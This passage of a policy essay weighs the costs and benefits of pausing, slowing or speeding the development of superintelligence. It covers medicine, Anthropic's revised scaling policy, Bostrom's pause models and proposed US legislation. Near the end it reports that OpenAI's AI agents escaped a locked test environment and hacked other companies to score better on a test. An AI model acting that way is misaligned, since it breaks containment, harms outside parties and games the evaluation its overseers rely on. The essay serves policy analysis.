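AI could also help by improving what goes into the trials, which the formula leaves out. If 10 of every 100 candidate drugs succeed now, and better AI raised that to 30, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs. A growing backlog of hypotheses might mean that science has enough ideas, or that it has too many poor ones and no good way to rank them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that choosing among ideas will become a central problem as reasoning becomes less scarce. When Google's Co-Scientist system proposed biomedical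 hypotheses, human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. It criticizes those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, but also those who cite clinical trials as an obstacle without considering how they could be made faster. Trials are slow partly because of regulation, and governments could change the rules or accept more testing by computer simulation.

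If they are right, the loss from delaying superintelligence is smaller than it looks, because slow trials would also hold back the treatments it developed. A government that made trials faster would save lives in all three worlds, without waiting for better AI. Funding and delivery matter in the same way, since even a better drug could reach patients in poor countries too late, as penicillin often does.

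The best evidence on how much medicine needs more advanced AI would come from drugs that AI helped to design. If they pass trials at a much higher rate than ordinary drugs, medicine was short of good ideas, and more capable AI would help a great deal. If they fail about as often, the limits lie elsewhere. Evidence on how well computer simulations predict trial results would also help, because good predictions would let AI replace some of the testing. Neither kind of evidence would reveal much about treatments for aging itself, where a trial might take decades to show that people live longer.

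### Whether specialized AI is a good substitute

Dædalus' *Summer 2026 Bulletin* (2026) notes that biologists can now look up a predicted structure for practically every known protein. Specialized AI such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made this possible, and building it did not require superintelligence. In weather forecasting, the system Aardvark Weather has replaced the full sequence of conventional calculations.

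If engineers could build a system like AlphaFold for every important problem in medicine, people would lose much less by going without superintelligence. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs are mostly in fields with strong data infrastructure. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out and depositing in a shared databank. Researchers who study aging have no comparable collection of treatments and results, and would need many years to create one.

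Specialized systems also help fewer people. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research, and few raise their hands. When he asks whether a junior PhD student would help, 80 to 90 percent say yes, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. This is only a show of hands, but it fits the range of work scientists do, since predicting protein structures is just one of the dozens of tasks an assistant can help with.

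Codreanu and colleagues found that general and specialized AI complement each other. Scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized ones for predictions and simulations in their own fields. So a ban on all general models would make the specialized ones less useful. A ban only on general models better than those of 2026 would do less damage, since scientists could keep combining the existing ones with new specialized systems. They would still lose what better general models could have added, such as the ability to write the software for a new specialized system in a day instead of a month.

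How much progress would be possible without more advanced AI depends on what today's models can't do. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI's mathematical breakthroughs are consistent with this, because proofs are unusually easy to check. If more capable general models could learn to do open-ended research well, specialized AI would be a poor substitute for them, and without them scientists would have to supply the missing judgment themselves. That would be slower, though scientists have made nearly all their discoveries this way.

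Laboratories could test fairly directly whether specialized AI can substitute for advances in general models. Some teams could use the newest specialized systems with a two-year-old general model, while similar teams used the newest of both. If the first group's results were nearly as good, specialized AI would be a close substitute over that period. The test would need repeating, because a two-year-old model might be adequate one year and badly outdated the next.

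### How dangerous the wait would be

People who wait for superintelligence also face unrelated dangers. Bostrom expects the risk to civilization to rise as other powerful technologies appear. In the bleakest version of this argument, a world that never gets advanced AI is more likely than not to end badly within a century, through engineered diseases, political decay or falling birth rates. Someone could believe this and still think AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying the world.

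Some pauses would be worthwhile even on those assumptions. Suppose the other dangers are spread evenly over the century, and a successful launch would end them. A pause then improves humanity's chances only if it cuts the 20 percent risk from AI to less than the figures below.

| Length of pause | If other dangers total 50% over a century | If they total 5% over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19.4% | 20.0% |
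| 10 years | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 18.8% |

If the risk from other dangers is 50 percent, a 30-year pause makes sense only if it almost eliminates the risk from AI. If the risk from other dangers is 5 percent, the pause needs to reduce the risk from AI by little more than one percentage point. People who disagree about long pauses may therefore have similar views about AI and disagree mostly about engineered diseases and political collapse.

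The 50 percent figure looks too high for this purpose. It combines extinction with outcomes from which later generations could recover, such as poverty and bad government, so it should not be weighed equally against a risk that everyone dies. Falling birth rates and decaying institutions would also take generations to cause the most harm. If most of the danger comes late in the century, a pause of a few years adds less risk than the table implies.

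The three worlds also differ in how dangerous they are. AI that falls short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. He finds that a doubling of death rates would modestly shorten the best pauses. Slowly improving AI would therefore give people better medicine than frozen AI would while they waited for superintelligence, but it could also give more of them the means to cause a catastrophe.

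No one can measure the chance of an extinction that hasn't happened, but some evidence would still be useful. Waiting to build more advanced AI would look riskier if tests showed that amateurs could make a dangerous virus with today's AI, and that danger would remain even if AI advanced no further. Waiting would look safer if countries learned to detect new diseases early and produce vaccines within weeks. Some other dangers can also be dealt with one at a time without superintelligence, as happened when scientists reduced one by stopping work toward mirror bacteria.

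## Slowing alone, slowing together and choosing what comes first

Bostrom's models treat the launch of superintelligence as a date that somebody picks, though he acknowledges that nobody has that much control. A company controls only its own actions, and a government can bind only the companies within its reach. Developers can slow down alone or together. Governments and funders can also try to change which technologies come first, or to speed everything up.

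### If one developer stops

Suppose one company leads in AI and its nearest rivals are three months behind. If it stops and the rivals continue at the same pace, the world gets superintelligence three months later. About 15 million people die in three months, so the company saves at most 15 million lives by continuing to build. It can't take credit for lives saved after that, because a rival's system would have saved them anyway.

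The same reasoning applies to the danger. If every company's system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the leader's decision to stop delays that risk by three months but barely changes it. The leader's managers can fairly say that someone else would have built it, but then they can't also take credit for curing cancer. The excuse also doesn't remove all the blame, just as Lewis's assassin still killed the dictator even though another assassin was ready to shoot.

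The answer changes if the leader is safer than its rivals. If its system has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and its rivals' systems have a 20 percent chance, launching first could save 400 million lives on average. A difference of 0.2 percentage points would matter as much as the three months. The case for building therefore depends much more on whether the company is safer than the rivals that would replace it than on the diseases its system might cure.

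Being safer also helps only if the first launch makes later ones less dangerous. If a rival launches anyway and the first system offers no protection, the world faces both risks, a combined 32 percent. And a company is a poor judge of its own safety, since every developer wants to believe it is the careful one.

The three-month figure assumes that the rivals' pace doesn't depend on the leader. They might slow down if they had nobody to copy or catch up with, or speed up by hiring the leader's staff.

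A leader can also use its lead for safety work and still launch first. If research is halving the risk every year, three months of work cuts it from 20 percent to about 17, saving an expected 250 million lives. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

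### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment, alone if necessary, unless it could put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

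Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, it supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Some safeguards it expected to need later might also be impossible without help from governments.

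The argument about competitors is sound for any pause longer than Anthropic's lead, but it applies equally to the benefits. If stopping would barely delay the dangers, it would barely delay the cures either. Anthropic therefore has to justify building AI by showing that it is safer than its rivals or makes them safer.

Anthropic's 2023 policy may have influenced its rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A calculation that holds the rivals' behavior fixed leaves out this influence, which could also lead them to weaken those frameworks now that Anthropic has dropped its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

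Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. That may well be the case now, if Bostrom is right that nobody is clearly ahead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would decide that at the time.

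### What a joint pause has to achieve

If every serious developer stops, nobody else continues the work, and both the benefits and the dangers are delayed for as long as the pause lasts. Each year of delay could result in up to 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. For people who count only deaths among those now alive, a pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

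Bostrom's models make a pause harder to justify because they assume a death rate of 2.5 percent, or about 200 million deaths a year, from the start. Today's population will die that fast only when it is much older, so the models make short pauses look about three times as harmful as they would be.

A pause also has to produce safety research or better safeguards, since the risk doesn't fall just because time passes. And it has to include every developer near the frontier, which nobody yet knows how to arrange. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because those tools don't exist, but they didn't ask for a pause itself.

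Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. This may be too pessimistic. A company that really believes a race could kill everyone should prefer to slow down if it knows that its rivals will. Its problem is then a lack of trust, which inspections might be enough to solve. In a true prisoner's dilemma, companies would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties.

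Some companies talk as if they would slow down if they could trust others to do the same. In June 2026, four months after giving up its own commitment, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing development as models become more capable was probably in everyone's interest. Investors may disagree, since Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

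### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several apply to a pause that covers too little. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses.

Other dangers come from enforcing a pause too well. The authorities would need strong powers of surveillance and control, which they might keep or abuse. If the pause turned out to be a mistake, no country would be left where development could continue. Governments can't easily avoid both sets of problems, because measures that prevent evasion also make a pause harder to escape.

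If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, a developer who resumes after six years can immediately use eight times as much, and the world will have had no practice with the systems that would have been built in between. Governments could reduce this jump by restricting chips and research as well, or by raising the limits in steps, but wider restrictions would also hold back more of the useful work.

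Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, and some could happen without a pause. Countries already compete over AI, for instance, and armies want it. His list is better evidence that the design of a pause matters than that pausing is a bad idea.

### Whether people could end it

Many supporters of a pause want it to be long but not permanent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a 2025 open letter, with over 50,000 signatories, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

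Bostrom worries that a pause could last indefinitely even if nobody intended it to. He compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people could decide it was too soon. Delay could also continue if the people in charge were always young or healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others would replace them by the time they grew old. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, except under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

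Past restrictions on technology give some support to each side. American restrictions on encryption soon collapsed, but the Philippines has kept golden rice off its farms, harming children with little political influence. Powerful people grow old and die too, so they would have a personal reason to end a ban on superintelligence if they believed superintelligence would bring cures.

The conditions for ending a pause therefore matter a great deal. The Philippine judges wanted "full scientific certainty", which is impossible for any new technology. A "broad scientific consensus" is easier to reach, but people could still disagree about whether it existed. A pause with an expiry date would end unless governments renewed it, so it would be less likely to become permanent but could end before the technology was safe.

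If a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, even a small chance that a pause became permanent would be a serious drawback. Suppose a pause cuts the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 percent but has a 10 percent chance of never ending. The chance of a good future then rises only from 80 to 81 percent. But a ban is less final than extinction, because a later generation could still lift it.

The *option value* argument for waiting is that people who wait can still launch later, after they have learned more. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is safe, and ten years of research would show for certain whether it is. If people launch now, everyone has a 50 percent chance of a very long life and a 50 percent chance of dying immediately. If they wait and launch only a safe system, nobody dies in a failed launch, but some people don't live to see a successful one.

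| Chance of dying in the next ten years | Chance of a very long life if people launch now | Chance if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a healthy young adult) | 50% | 49.5% |
| 8% (roughly the world average) | 50% | 46% |
| 60% (someone very old or ill) | 50% | 20% |

Waiting is clearly better for most people in this example, because they give up a few percentage points to avoid a 50% chance of immediate death. A very old or ill person could reasonably prefer to launch now. Waiting keeps the choice open for humanity, but not for the people who die during the wait.

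The example also depends on the research giving a clear answer. If people learn nothing in ten years and launch anyway, they have only lost time. Bostrom points out that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that would launch regardless of the results gains nothing by waiting for them.

### Changing the order

*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. Suppose a new weapon will become possible in 10 years and a defense against it in 15, and each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5 percent. If funders bring the defense forward by three years and governments delay the weapon's technology by two, the gap disappears, whereas doubling the speed of everything would only halve it.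 People would, however, wait two extra years for any benefits of the dangerous technology.

Drago gives renewable energy as an example. Governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. The Apollo program similarly gave the makers of integrated circuits an early market. These examples show that people can speed up a technology, but they are weaker evidence that people can delay one, since the world kept burning coal while renewable energy improved.

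A substitute for a dangerous technology has to do enough of the same job that people will accept it. Drago proposes developing AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and doing so now, while workers still have money to spend on tools that keep them employed. In Arthur's example of lock-in, too, supporting the better technology was much cheaper before its rival had many users. But Barnett and colleagues expect AI that fully replaces workers to be far more competitive in the long run. If they are right, governments would have to protect the substitute indefinitely, and countries that didn't would have an advantage.

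Changing the order also takes foresight. Drago notes that harmful technologies usually create a market for remedies, but the remedies tend to come after the harm. That delay was tolerable with industrialization, because people had a long time to develop cleaner energy before climate change became catastrophic. It wouldn't be tolerable with a technology that could kill everyone as soon as it launched.

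People can't always tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could distinguish living mirror cells from the useful chemistry related to them. Dangerous and useful capabilities are harder to separate in general AI models, because a model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a virus. The safest investments are protections that would be useful in almost any future, such as early detection of new diseases. Funders can support these at no cost beyond the money, without knowing exactly which danger will come first.

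### Going faster

Bostrom's paper also makes a good argument for acceleration, though only for part of the path to deployment. In one version of his model, a decision-maker chooses how quickly engineers build a system capable of superintelligence and how long they then pause before deploying it. The best launch date is often earlier than it would otherwise have been. In one case, engineers would normally need five years to build the system, but the best launch date is after only 1.3 years. About 230 million people die in the 3.7 years saved.

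Bostrom sums up the plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists, so building it early leaves more time for a productive pause without making people wait longer overall.

Bostrom's argument that priority for the worst-off favors speed also applies to poor countries, where people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though the populations are younger. The argument weakens if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years. The old would then benefit little from a successful launch, while the young would have the most to lose if it failed. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less valuable mainly when it brings illness and loneliness.

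The plan works only if developers stop before deployment. Companies that had raced to build the system would have rivals close behind, so they could pause for long only if those rivals did too. Acceleration could make it harder to agree on a joint pause by leaving less time to negotiate.

The system also has to be safe to keep and study. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Those agents did limited damage, but a superintelligent system that escaped during testing might make the planned pause irrelevant.

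Nobody has yet observed the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects. He also doubts that anyone could change the arrival date much, since it depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks small changes to the pause before deployment probably matter more than equally small changes to the arrival date. So even on his own account, arranging a good pause before deployment seems a better use of effort than trying to bring the arrival date forward.

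### What Congress is considering

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made several proposals that would affect the pace of AI, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest. The act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. Under the draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them.

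This would let the companies covered by the law slow down together. Caution would also put each of them at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals would face the same regulator. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research by requiring human oversight. If other kinds of AI work continued, this would change the order in which technologies are developed.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, six times the three-month lead in the earlier example. The government would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halts, but according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), this power is meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would therefore be a poor tool for setting the pace of AI development before the other measures start.

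Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. This fits the late pause in Bostrom's plan, since a company could build a system quickly and then have to wait for regulators' approval. But a release rule does less to address dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model or using it internally. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well.

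A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking could help governments decide when a pause would be most useful, though it wouldn't slow anyone down itself.

A company can stop alone without any of these laws. Acceleration doesn't need them either, and the approval rules and growth limits would mostly hinder it.

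An American slowdown would have the same weakness as a single company's, because Chinese developers could carry on. It would then delay the benefits and dangers of AI by at most the length of the American lead, unless the extra time made American systems safer. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear losing that lead to China. A longer pause would need an international agreement. Bostrom suggests one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.
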